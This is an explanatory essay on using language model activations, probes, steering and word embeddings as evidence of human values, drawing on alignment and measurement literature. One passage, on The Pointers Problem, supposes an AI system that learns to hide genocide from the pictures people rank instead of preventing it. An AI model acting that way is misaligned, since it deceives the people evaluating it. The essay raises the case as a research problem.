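# Reading model internals as evidence about human values

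## What does it mean to measure human values by looking inside a model?

Language models are programs that learn to predict text by training on a very large body of human writing. In the process, they learn to represent text internally as numbers, and some of those numbers vary with what people approve of, prefer or forbid. Social scientists have long measured such values with surveys. Some researchers now ask whether a model's internal numbers could also be used to measure them, and whether the results could help AI developers decide what their systems should aim for.

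BERT, a language model from Google, learned by filling in missing words, mainly in English books and Wikipedia, and was not taught ethics. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) used BERT's internal numbers to score short phrases from -1 (things one should not do) to 1 (things one should do). "Killing people" scored -1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. The team also asked people yes-or-no questions about the same actions and rescaled the answers to the same range. The scores were -1.0 and 0.3 among 29 students, and -0.8 and 0.1 among 234 online respondents.

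The two phrases share their most alarming word, so a program that only counted bad words would have given them similar scores. BERT's scores for them are far apart, roughly in line with people's judgments. It is much less clear what the 0.4 measures.

### From text to vectors

A language model splits its input into words or pieces of words and converts each piece into a vector, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. Older systems used word embeddings, which give each word a single vector learned from the words that occur near it, so "killing" has the same vector in every sentence. In BERT and its successors, the vector depends on the surrounding text, a change that Nelson and Einhorn, in *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, regard as a significant advance for the study of culture. These models pass their vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts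 every vector based on the vectors around it. The vector at a given layer for a given text is called an activation. "Killing" has a different activation next to "time" than next to "people", so activations can be used to distinguish the two uses of the word.

A direction is a line through this space along which some property increases. To score a text along it, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the products. An activation of (2, -1, 5) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give a score of 1.2 - 0.8 + 0 = 0.4. The 5 doesn't affect the score because the direction's third number is 0. Any score of this kind discards most of what the activation contains. BERT's moral scores are calculated this way and then rescaled, using a direction that the team derived from verbs they had picked by hand, such as "steal" and "help".

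Another way to get a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that works on activations. A researcher collects activations for many acts that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, then fits a formula that separates the two groups. The formula is usually σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights that gives the direction, b is an offset, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the labels, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also be relying on something that only correlates with the labels, such as how violent the wording is.

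Probes can only find what someone thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder can find features without labels. It is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with a penalty that keeps nearly all the weights f at zero for any one text. Each direction d is a feature. A researcher names a feature, for example "apologies", by reading the texts on which it is active, and this interpretation can be wrong.

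In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h while the model is running, replacing h with h + αv, and sees how the output changes. If adding an "approval" direction makes the model's descriptions of theft more favorable, the direction can affect what the model writes. A probe can't show this because it only reads the activations. However, a large enough push along almost any direction will disturb the output somehow.

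### Why look beyond what people say and do?

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, instead of writing it down in advance. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) describes an emerging view among safety researchers that a system is less likely to pursue a badly specified goal if it starts out uncertain about human values and learns them by observation. What it learns could inform an alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or instructions that an AI system is meant to follow. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses "alignment target" more narrowly, for a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective.

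Most work on value learning starts from behaviour, which provides limited evidence of what people value. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that many different goals would make any observed behaviour the best thing to do, so choosing among them requires assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour also provides little evidence about what people value in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, adds that people care about far more than their actions could ever demonstrate, and proposes inferring some of their values from their other values.

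Developers can also ask people what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant method, they show raters alternative answers, train a second model to predict which answers the raters favour, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. A rater's choice doesn't show the reason for it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values fell below a quarter. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it: some wanted sourced claims, some expert opinion, and some the airing of unpopular views. The answers were about 40 words long, so they reflect what was on people's minds more than what they would say after an hour's thought.

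A more basic worry is that some raters have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research, including a 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In their own analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict therefore depends heavily on which raters one counts, though this doesn't show that the remaining raters are right. They expect ratings to be reliable where one answer is clearly better than another, and least reliable on contested questions of value.

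This is why there is interest in a third source, models trained on human writing. That writing includes laws, quarrels, apologies and advice columns as well as records of choices. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that a good enough predictor of such text may already contain a usable concept of human values. Klingefjord and colleagues consider a version of this idea in which developers tell a model to be "good" or "wise" and rely on what it has absorbed about those words. They object that nobody could inspect the values the model was using, and that those values might be merely average or skewed by the training text. Reading the model's internals could make its values easier to inspect, but it wouldn't correct any skew in them.

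### Norms, preferences and values

People use "value", "norm" and "preference" loosely, and a reading of a model's internals may measure one and not the others. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines values as what people care about and norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. It may come from a value, or from addiction, social pressure or a passing fad, and the ranking looks the same in every case. For example, someone who puts career before family could be ambitious or could be giving in to other people's expectations.

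Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. In their example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to catch up with an old friend considers both whether it is open, which matters only as a means, and whether it allows for an intimate conversation, which reflects something they care about for its own sake.

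BERT's scores come closest to norms, since the team built its direction from questions of the form "Should I…?". The 0.4 for "killing time" suggests that little forbids it, but doesn't justify concluding that anybody holds it as a value. A single direction also ranks every act against every other, whether or not people could do so. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to numerical scales of preference partly because some human values may be incommensurable, with no common unit for trading one against another.

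### Four things a reading might measure

At the least, a reading of a model's internals reflects associations in the text the model was trained on. In English books, "killing time" presumably appears near mentions of waiting rooms and card games, and "killing people" near mentions of trials and wars. If we claim only that the reading reflects such associations, the evidence is fairly direct, since we can check the corpus.

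To make a claim about a population's beliefs, researchers also have to establish which population wrote the text and whether its members write the way they think. According to Nelson and Einhorn, sociologists used to train a small model on writing from one known community or period, so they knew whose perspective it captured. Today's large models are trained on text from many languages, communities and centuries, so their associations no longer belong to any identifiable group.

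What people would endorse on reflection is different again. Gabriel separates the preferences people reveal from those they would have if they were rational and informed. He agrees with the economist Amartya Sen that people who have lived with deprivation often come to want less than they are entitled to. He also argues that we can't work out what people ought to do from what they do or already believe, because they could be mistaken, so inference from human data cannot by itself solve the alignment problem. For example, a model trained on slaveholders' letters might give an excellent reading of what they believed about slavery, but that reading would be no guide to what they should have believed.

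Measurements inside a model can also be about the model's own dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave. A model can represent the fact that people condemn something without that fact determining its output. For example, BERT's direction puts "harming strangers" at -1.0, yet when Schramowski and colleagues had BERT complete a sentence calling harming strangers a certain kind of behaviour, its top three words were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural". This gap matters more for current systems because a base model has only learned to predict text, whereas post-training, the later stage that turns it into an assistant, is designed to shape its behaviour. A steering experiment gives good evidence about a model's dispositions and almost none about a population's beliefs, while the reverse is true of a survey.

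### What a thermometer can teach

A thermometer's reading is the height of a column of mercury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* stresses that inferring the room's temperature from that reading takes assumptions about the instrument, its surroundings and its calibration. The scale also needs careful interpretation. For example, 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero is arbitrary. BERT's score of -1.0 for "killing people" is also partly a convention, since the team divided all its scores by the one largest in magnitude, which was the score for that phrase.

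*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) defines a construct as an abstraction that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Socioeconomic status is a construct often measured by income, though income is a poor measure for an artist with a fortune and no salary. Moral approval is also a construct. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should define a construct before building an instrument to measure it, so that disputes about the definition are not mistaken for disputes about whether the instrument works. For model internals, that would mean saying in advance which of the four objects a direction is supposed to capture.

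A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model of teaching quality that scored a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. For a language model, simply repeating the measurement is too easy a test, because the same network normally computes the same activation for the same text. Rewording the question or retraining the model from scratch is a better test. Human readers don't set a very high standard for reliability. Two people who coded the same sample of answers for Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale reached an agreement of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

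Construct validity, the degree to which an instrument measures what people say it measures, is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and judge it by several kinds of evidence. One kind is convergent validity, which is agreement with other measurements of the same thing. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how a nineteenth-century physicist measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and all of them gave about -40°C.

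A measurement has discriminant validity when it is independent of measurements of different things. The earliest thermometers lacked it because they were open to the atmosphere, so their readings changed with air pressure as well as heat. A moral direction might similarly track how pleasant a phrase sounds. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) raises the same doubt about models' answers to questions about values, which sentiment or the wording of the prompt can distort.

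An instrument has predictive validity if it can predict something related that wasn't used to build it, as a temperature reading can predict whether a pond will freeze overnight. A direction built from verbs should predict how people judge whole situations they have never seen.

All these checks share a problem, which is that no one has the true values to compare against. Thermometer makers faced the same problem because they needed to know which fluid expanded evenly with temperature, but had only thermometers to test this with. Granados Mateo describes how Henri Victor Regnault tested for consistency instead of correctness, by comparing thermometers of the same kind that were built differently. Mercury thermometers made of different glass drifted more than 5°C apart at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This gave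 more reason to trust air thermometers, though it didn't prove them correct.

Anyone comparing directions across models can take the same approach, but Jacobs and Wallach caution that agreement between instruments is reassuring only if they do not share a flaw. For example, different scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending probably agree when they all count arrests instead of crimes, and that agreement hides the flaw. Similarly, two language models could agree about right and wrong because they were trained on much the same web pages.

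## Why would a text predictor contain human values, and why is finding them hard?

Two models might agree about right and wrong because they share training data, but another reason may be that any good predictor of people has to represent human values, much as a good predictor of forests has to represent trees. John Wentworth made this more hopeful argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020), a post about whether AI systems could end up with human values without any special effort from their developers. He put the chance of that at about 10%, but much of his argument is about what a predictor learns, which matters for measuring values by reading a model's internals.

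### A simulation that nobody could read

What people value affects what they do and write. When a charity's treasurer discovers a fraud, her next letter is easier to predict if we know whether she cares more about honesty or the charity's survival. A system that predicts people well enough must therefore hold information about their values in some form.

Wentworth's extreme case is a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so it would contain their values in the same sense that their bodies do. But nobody could read the values out of it, because it would consist of facts about molecules, none of them labelled "loyalty". To measure loyalty, a researcher would need a rule for which patterns of molecules count as being loyal. Wentworth calls supplying such a rule "pointing" to values, and he thinks it is harder than learning them. Accurate prediction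 therefore doesn't guarantee that a researcher could find the values in a model.

### Why trees are easier to find

A molecular simulation of a forest would have the same problem, since nothing in it would be labelled "tree". But researchers do find simple representations of trees in trained neural networks, sometimes a single neuron and sometimes a direction in activation space. *Alignment By Default* points out that these representations appear in networks with different designs and training data.

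Wentworth's explanation is that a network has limited capacity and can't track every molecule, so it needs summaries that preserve whatever is useful for predicting other things. The exact pattern of an oak's bark affects almost nothing a mile away, because noise swamps its influence. But knowing that the tree is an oak helps predict its acorns, its autumn leaves and what other oaks look like. A natural abstraction is a summary that keeps the information that is relevant far away and doesn't depend much on exactly what "far away" means.

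The broader hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) set out the mathematics behind it and criticise the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, accepted much of the idea in a comment on *Alignment By Default*, but added that what a system learns depends on the kinds of pattern it is built to look for as well as on the world, and that naturalness is a matter of degree. For example, people can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", though it would hardly ever occur to them.

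### Are values like trees?

Human values look like a poor candidate for a natural abstraction, since they are a jumble of motives that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that a tree is a biological jumble too, and "tree" is still a useful summary. He thinks "human" is natural in the same way, and that values are part of the information it contains, as a branching pattern is part of the information in "tree". He gave about a 70% chance that neural networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values. (He calls this an "embedding", but he doesn't mean a word embedding.)

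If he is right, developers would need far fewer examples to teach a system about values. Byrnes compares this to watching a stranger who speaks no English point at two power outlets in turn. You would guess that the stranger means outlets, rather than "places to keep a screwdriver away from", because you already have the concept of an outlet. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the post, thought this part of the argument could be made rigorous, but added that developers would always need some examples.

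Wentworth gave only a 10-20% chance that later training would then use the concept. Multiplying this by 70% gives 7-14%, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. He roughly halved that estimate for the long term. These are one researcher's guesses and aren't based on experiments.

He has since qualified the 70%. In a later comment on *Alignment By Default*, he drew a distinction that he said nearly everyone he had discussed it with had missed. He is confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values themselves are, because they vary far more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. For example, two people arguing about fox hunting agree on what a fox is and roughly on what suffering is, and a model needs both concepts to follow the argument. They disagree about how much a fox's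 suffering should count against a rural tradition, and there may be no single answer for the model to represent.

Even a simple representation of values could go unrecognised because, as Wentworth notes, we don't know what kind of object to look for. It could be a ranking of outcomes, a set of rules, a collection of feelings or something nobody has thought of.

### The rival: what people say they value

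Researchers train probes for values on labels taken from survey answers, ratings and lists of good and bad acts, all of which record what people say. A text predictor almost certainly represents what people say about values, since that is part of what it has to predict. It probably has several such representations, because priests, teenagers and company spokesmen say different things.

Suppose a team asks people whether they approve of 1,000 acts, and for 100 of those acts people give the respectable answer instead of the one that reflects what they care about. A direction in the model's internals that tracks what people say could match all 1,000 labels, while one that tracks what they care about could match only 900. A probe trained for accuracy would find the first direction. Collecting 10,000 labels in the same way would only add evidence for the wrong direction.

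Wentworth's plan in *Alignment By Default* therefore relies on labels that are good enough to lead the system to its concept of human values, but too noisy for it to work out how people produced them. He concedes that such data may not exist.

Byrnes points out that the rival concept could be found without labels, by giving a model the words "human values" and seeing which neurons respond. He doubts this would work well, and he expects the concept behind the words to be a mess of contradictions. He thinks an AI system that pursued "human values" as people use the phrase in an average YouTube video would produce a lot of performative virtue and do little to improve the world.

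In the later *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth roughly identifies a person's values with whatever they yearn for when they imagine it, and "goodness" with the messages people spread about what others should value. One of his examples is gay men in societies that condemned homosexuality. The condemnation mostly failed to change whom they were attracted to, though it often made them ashamed or led them to hide the attraction. If a model were trained on what such a society published, its training text would presumably contain far more of the condemnation than of the attraction.

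Not everyone accepts this use of "values". One commenter counted helping sick friends among their values, even though they wrote that shopping for a sick friend is merely annoying to think about. Their use of the word is closer to Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of values as criteria for choosing.

For someone studying norms, what people say one should do is close to the right thing to measure. A direction like BERT's, which captures these statements, would be misleading only if someone took it as a measure of what people want.

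### Caring about things out of sight

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes another difficulty, which would remain even if people were perfectly honest and rational. An AI system might show someone pictures of possible futures and ask for a ranking. The person ranks the ones with mass graves last, so the system learns to keep mass graves out of the pictures. It could do that by preventing genocide or by hiding it. The person cares about the killing whether or not they ever hear of it, but their rankings can only reflect what they noticed. People also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, so those choices can't show how much they care.

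Some of the things people care about don't exist. For example, someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy. An accurate model of the world would contain no ghosts, so the wish would refer to nothing in it. An AI system that adopted the person's own picture of the world could represent the wish, but it would predict less accurately wherever that picture was wrong.

A text predictor has an advantage over the molecular simulation. People write about ghosts, distant strangers and unreported crimes, so the model needs to represent these things in something like the terms people use. That may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know what people care about, but if a developer wants an AI system to act on people's wishes about them, someone still has to decide what, if anything, would satisfy those wishes.

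### One act, opposite preferences

Many goals fit the same behaviour, as Gabriel points out, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this is true even of a complete record of what someone does. They model a person as two components. A reward function R scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those scores into behaviour. The person's policy π is what they would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer can see π but has to infer both p and R.

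The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

A small example comes from the discussion under Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. Someone picks up a kitchen knife and could either make a sandwich or stab themselves. They make a sandwich. At least three accounts fit:

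| What the person wants | Score for sandwich | Score for stabbing | How the person chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | 1 | -1 | Takes the highest score | Sandwich |
| Injury | -1 | 1 | Takes the lowest score | Sandwich |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Makes the sandwich regardless | Sandwich |

Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves every action unchanged. If -p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then -p(-R) = p(R).

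Nobody would believe that the person wants to be injured. The commenter who proposed the example thought that one look at ordinary behaviour was enough to rule out such accounts. That is enough if we assume that people usually act to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't come from the observation. Armstrong replied that the absurd accounts are easy to exclude one at a time, but that a great many others remain. Some of them aren't absurd. A smoker who lights another cigarette may prefer smoking and be acting rationally, or may prefer to quit and be acting from addiction. People seriously defend both interpretations, even though they imply opposite preferences.

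Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The absurd accounts are simple by this measure, because each adds only a few instructions to a program that reproduces the behaviour. A realistic account would also have to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of these effects and the reasons for them.

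They conjecture that the realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this mainly with qualitative arguments. They could be wrong, because the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by representing that person's wants and biases. Occam's razor would then lead to something near the truth. Reversed preferences would still be a problem, since the reversed account differs from the realistic one by only two minus signs.

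An AI system that acts on what it infers about people's values could make serious mistakes. If it assumes nothing about how rational people are, then for any choice it makes, some reward function fits the evidence and makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply. They don't regard this as hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

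### Would looking inside settle it?

Their theorem is about behaviour, but Armstrong argues that knowing the mechanism wouldn't settle the matter either, even for an observer who knew all of a person's brain wiring. He gives the example of a simple agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the next flip, and so on. The agent might like the first button and be coerced by the switch into pressing the second, or it might like the second and be freed by the switch to press it. The switch might also change which button it likes. We can't tell which of these is true, even though we know everything about how the agent works.

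This example is persuasive partly because the agent has so little inside it. A commenter objected that with a living creature, one could study whether the switch harms it. A brain might also contain a part that stores stable rankings, which other parts use before acting. That part would be a good candidate for the person's preferences. Calling it "preferences" would still be an interpretation, but one with much more evidence than behaviour alone could provide. Access to internals can therefore make some accounts much more plausible than others, though we would still need assumptions.

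A language model's internals are a step further from human values than a brain is, because they model people's writing. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, warns that simple variables extracted from a person's behaviour will typically mix preferences with beliefs and biases. A direction in a language model could easily mix them too. A low approval score for nuclear power might reflect concern for future generations or a mistaken belief about how often reactors fail.

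Labels can help to separate preferences from biases. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of each let a system treat psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as information about what people want. In the pessimistic scenario, the examples aren't enough. The system can predict what the papers contain, but it treats them only as more human behaviour, much as one might predict a dishonest politician's promises without believing them. Armstrong gives reasons to take this scenario seriously. Some biases closely resemble tastes, and moral concern about purity seems to reuse part of the emotion of disgust, so the categories may not be cleanly separate even in people.

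Current language models look closer to the optimistic scenario. They can easily explain that a smoker who lights another cigarette may want to quit. Human writing often distinguishes what people want from what they do, and a model that predicts this writing can learn the assumptions behind the distinction. But these are the writers' assumptions, and they aren't universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Training on text therefore avoids the theorem's obstacle by supplying the missing assumptions, but it also brings back the rival concept, because the model has learned how people describe each other's values.

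### If values come from language

The gap between values and descriptions of values would be smaller if people got their values from language. Outside emergencies, hunger and pain don't determine most of a person's choices. People often choose based on ideas about what someone like them should do, and they pick up many of those ideas from parents, teachers, friends and books. On this view, a text predictor learns from much the same material as a child does, and the associations in the text would be among the causes of people's values as well as a record of them.

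Some replies to *Human Values ≠ Goodness* support this view. Byrnes describes a 12-year-old girl who has learned from older teenagers and celebrities that a crop top with giant sweatpants looks wonderful. Her enthusiasm is sincere, and she would feel insulted if someone told her she was only copying. Another commenter mentions communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it. Wentworth accepts that such ideas are part of a person's values once they produce the yearning by themselves, wherever they came from.

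There are also good objections. Some desires persist even when a culture condemns them, as Wentworth's example of gay men shows. Others are never written down. Byrnes gives the example of a 12-year-old who loves arranging her pillows a particular way at night and has never told anyone. A child also learns from hunger, punishment and affection, which connect words like "good" to things the child wants. A base model has no such experiences, so its internals can at best show what the words mean to people, not how strongly the words motivate them.

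The hardest objection concerns norms that people repeat without adopting. The girl's parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, and she rolls her eyes. Written English contains much more praise for kindness than for giant sweatpants, so a model trained on it would probably score kindness higher. To find out which of the two she actually values, one would have to ask her, or watch what she wears and how she treats people.

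## How do word embeddings measure culture, and do they agree with surveys?

Asking people is also the main way to check a measurement taken from text. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with word embeddings, older systems that give each word a single vector. Since the mid-2010s, social scientists have used them to measure how feminine a job sounds or how upper-class a sport seems, and some have then asked people the same questions.

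### Learning from neighbouring words

The best-known embedding method, word2vec, dates from 2013. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, explains how one version learns. It starts by giving every word a random vector. It then takes a short stretch of text with one word missing, such as "the nurse checked the ___ before breakfast". It averages the vectors of the words around the gap and predicts the word whose vector is most similar to that average. After each wrong prediction, it adjusts the vectors slightly so that the right word would be a better match next time. Over thousands of attempts, words that fit the same gaps acquire similar vectors. Another version predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

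Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) point out in *The Geometry of Culture* that "doctor" and "lawyer" will have similar vectors if both occur near "work" or "office", even if the two words never appear in the same sentence. The differences between vectors can also be meaningful. In the standard example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" seems to run roughly along a gender direction.

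Engineers built word2vec to process language, not to test a theory of meaning. But Arseniev-Koehler argues that researchers who use it to study culture can end up adopting three premises of structural linguistics, a theory about a century old. The first is that meaning is relational, so a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and not from the thing it refers to. On this view, a common misspelling means the same as the correct spelling if people use the two in the same way. The second is that meaning is coherent, so people share one underlying system even though they use words inconsistently. The third is that we can study this system as if it were static, just as we can describe the positions of chess pieces without knowing the moves that led to them.

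Word vectors are relational, so the position of "murder" depends on words such as "arrest" and "victim", and the program has no other information about what murder is. Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes a weak interpretation of this, in which how people use a word merely correlates with what it means, from a strong one, in which the pattern of use is the meaning and people learn it from that pattern. Measuring values requires only the weak interpretation, which is also much easier to defend.

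Coherence is a more doubtful premise. Critics of structuralism have long objected that people use cultural symbols in strikingly incoherent ways. If half the writers in a corpus use "freedom" to mean low taxes and the other half use it to mean civil rights, word2vec still produces one vector, which may not match either meaning. The premise that culture is static is easier to work around, since researchers can train a separate model on each period and compare them.

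### Two ways to score a word

One of the two main instruments comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, and they are quicker when flowers share a response with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published a version for text in 2017, the Word Embedding Association Test. Their 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, explains the method in detail. It replaces reaction times with cosine similarities. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant words, the association score is

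s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.10 to the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.20. The test then compares two sets of words, such as flowers X and insects Y:

d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The effect size d is the gap between flowers and insects divided by how much the words vary overall. It can't exceed 2. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers regroup the same words into two arbitrary sets of equal size and calculate how often the gap would be at least as large.

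They ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. GloVe is an embedding method that compresses counts of how often words occur together. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, so they couldn't pick words to suit the result.

| Comparison | Effect size in text | Effect size in people | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.50 | 1.35 | 32 |
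| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.53 | 1.66 | 32 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.41 | 1.17 | 26 |
| Male names closer to career, female names to family | 1.81 | 0.72 | 38,797 |

Every association runs in the same direction in the text as in people, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes. The text version treats words as its subjects, so its effect size depends on how much words differ from each other, while the human one depends on how people respond. The 1.81 in the last row therefore doesn't mean that web text is two and a half times as stereotyped as the public. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

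The other instrument is the semantic axis. A researcher lists pairs of opposites, such as rich and poor or priceless and worthless, subtracts the second vector in each pair from the first, and averages the differences:

axis = average of (p₁ − p₂) over all the pairs

A word's score is its cosine similarity to the axis. In an invented two-dimensional example, the rich-poor axis is (1, 0), "golf" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "boxing" is at (-0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Golf scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and boxing scores -0.28. The similarity between the two sports is -0.168 + 0.768 = 0.6, which is fairly high, perhaps because both words appear near "match" and "champion". Their scores still have opposite signs because the axis is 0 in the second coordinate, where the two words are close.

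The two instruments are closely related. Subtracting the average of B from the average of A also gives an axis, and if all the word vectors have length 1, s(w, A, B) is the dot product of w with that axis.

Measuring a word's position between two opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", can match people's judgments better than measuring how close it is to one of them. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested both methods on features such as size and danger in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.47 using both ends of each scale and only 0.06 using one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is likely because "big" and "small" are both words for size and occur in similar contexts. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share and leaves the contrast.

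### Class in a century of books

Kozlowski and colleagues used semantic axes to study how Americans understood social class during the twentieth century. They trained a separate word2vec model for each decade from the 1900s to the 1990s on Google's collection of five-word sequences from digitised books. In each model they built axes for affluence, education, cultivation (refined taste), status, morality, gender and employment (from worker to owner). They could then measure a word's position on an axis and the angle between two axes. A cosine similarity near zero between two axes means that the distinctions are largely unrelated.

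Most of these relationships hardly changed in a hundred years. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close together, and all three were nearly unrelated to employment. Any link between employment and morality was negative, with owners on the less moral side. Affluence leaned slightly feminine, although men earned and owned more. The nouns with the highest affluence scores in the 1900s included "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", and the team suggests that wealthy families displayed their money through what women wore.

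Education was the main exception. Its link with affluence was weak in 1900 but the strongest of all by the 1990s. Among words with the same cultivation score, those with higher education scores tended to score slightly lower on affluence in the first half of the century, but clearly higher by the 1990s. So education seems to have been associated with wealth at first only because it was associated with refinement, and later directly.

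Individual words moved much more than the axes did. The words nearest the owner end included "lords", "governor" and "bishop" in the early decades, and "speculator" and "mogul" later. But the words nearest the worker end came to include "patient" and "expectancy". Kozlowski and colleagues say that one could always invent a reason for this, and that it may be a statistical fluke. The same procedure produced "mogul", so the odd result for "patient" is a reason to be cautious about the more plausible one too.

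In the first of two comparisons with people's answers, they asked 398 Americans in 2016 and 2017 to rate 59 words, including foods, sports, first names and music genres, on scales from 0 to 100 for class, gender and race. They compared the average ratings with scores from three embeddings, trained on recent books, news and web pages. The correlations were 0.53 to 0.58 for class, 0.76 to 0.90 for gender and 0.27 to 0.75 for race.

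The other comparison used ratings from the 1950s, when psychologists asked 30 college students to rate 360 words on 20 scales. The team matched 349 of the words to the model trained on 1950s books. All 20 correlations were positive, and six were above 0.60, including those for good-bad and kind-cruel. This shows that an axis can recover evaluative judgments from the same period as the text. Thirty students are a narrow sample, though, and Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to a fairly elite "literary public" whose writing reached print.

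### Facts and ratings

Researchers can also compare embeddings with facts, not just with the beliefs that surveys record. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) measured whether each occupation's vector was nearer to words for women or words for men, and compared the result with the share of its workers who were women. In an embedding trained on Google News, this measure accounted for about 50% of the variation between occupations, equivalent to a correlation of 0.71. Caliskan and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.90 for 50 occupations in web text, so the choice of occupations, corpus and formula makes a considerable difference.

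The results were weaker for ethnic groups, which Garg and colleagues represented by common surnames. Their measure accounted for 28% of the variation in the share of Hispanic workers and 6.5% for Asian workers. They couldn't include Black Americans because Black and white Americans share too many common surnames.

They repeated the gender analysis with historical text for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The measure accounted for at least 12% of the variation in every decade, and a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women throughout. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score for occupations became less male as women's share of the jobs rose. But jobs with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to the words for men, so the text reflected more than who did the work.

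Agreement with a census is weak evidence about attitudes. Writers use "she" near "nurse" partly because most nurses are women, so an embedding could learn the association even from writers who all believed more men should become nurses. Garg and colleagues therefore also used two surveys, from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated how strongly they associated adjectives such as "headstrong" and "fickle" with men or women. The embeddings accounted for only about 10% of the variation in these ratings or a little more, a correlation of just over 0.3. They tracked who held which jobs more closely than they tracked stereotypes about character.

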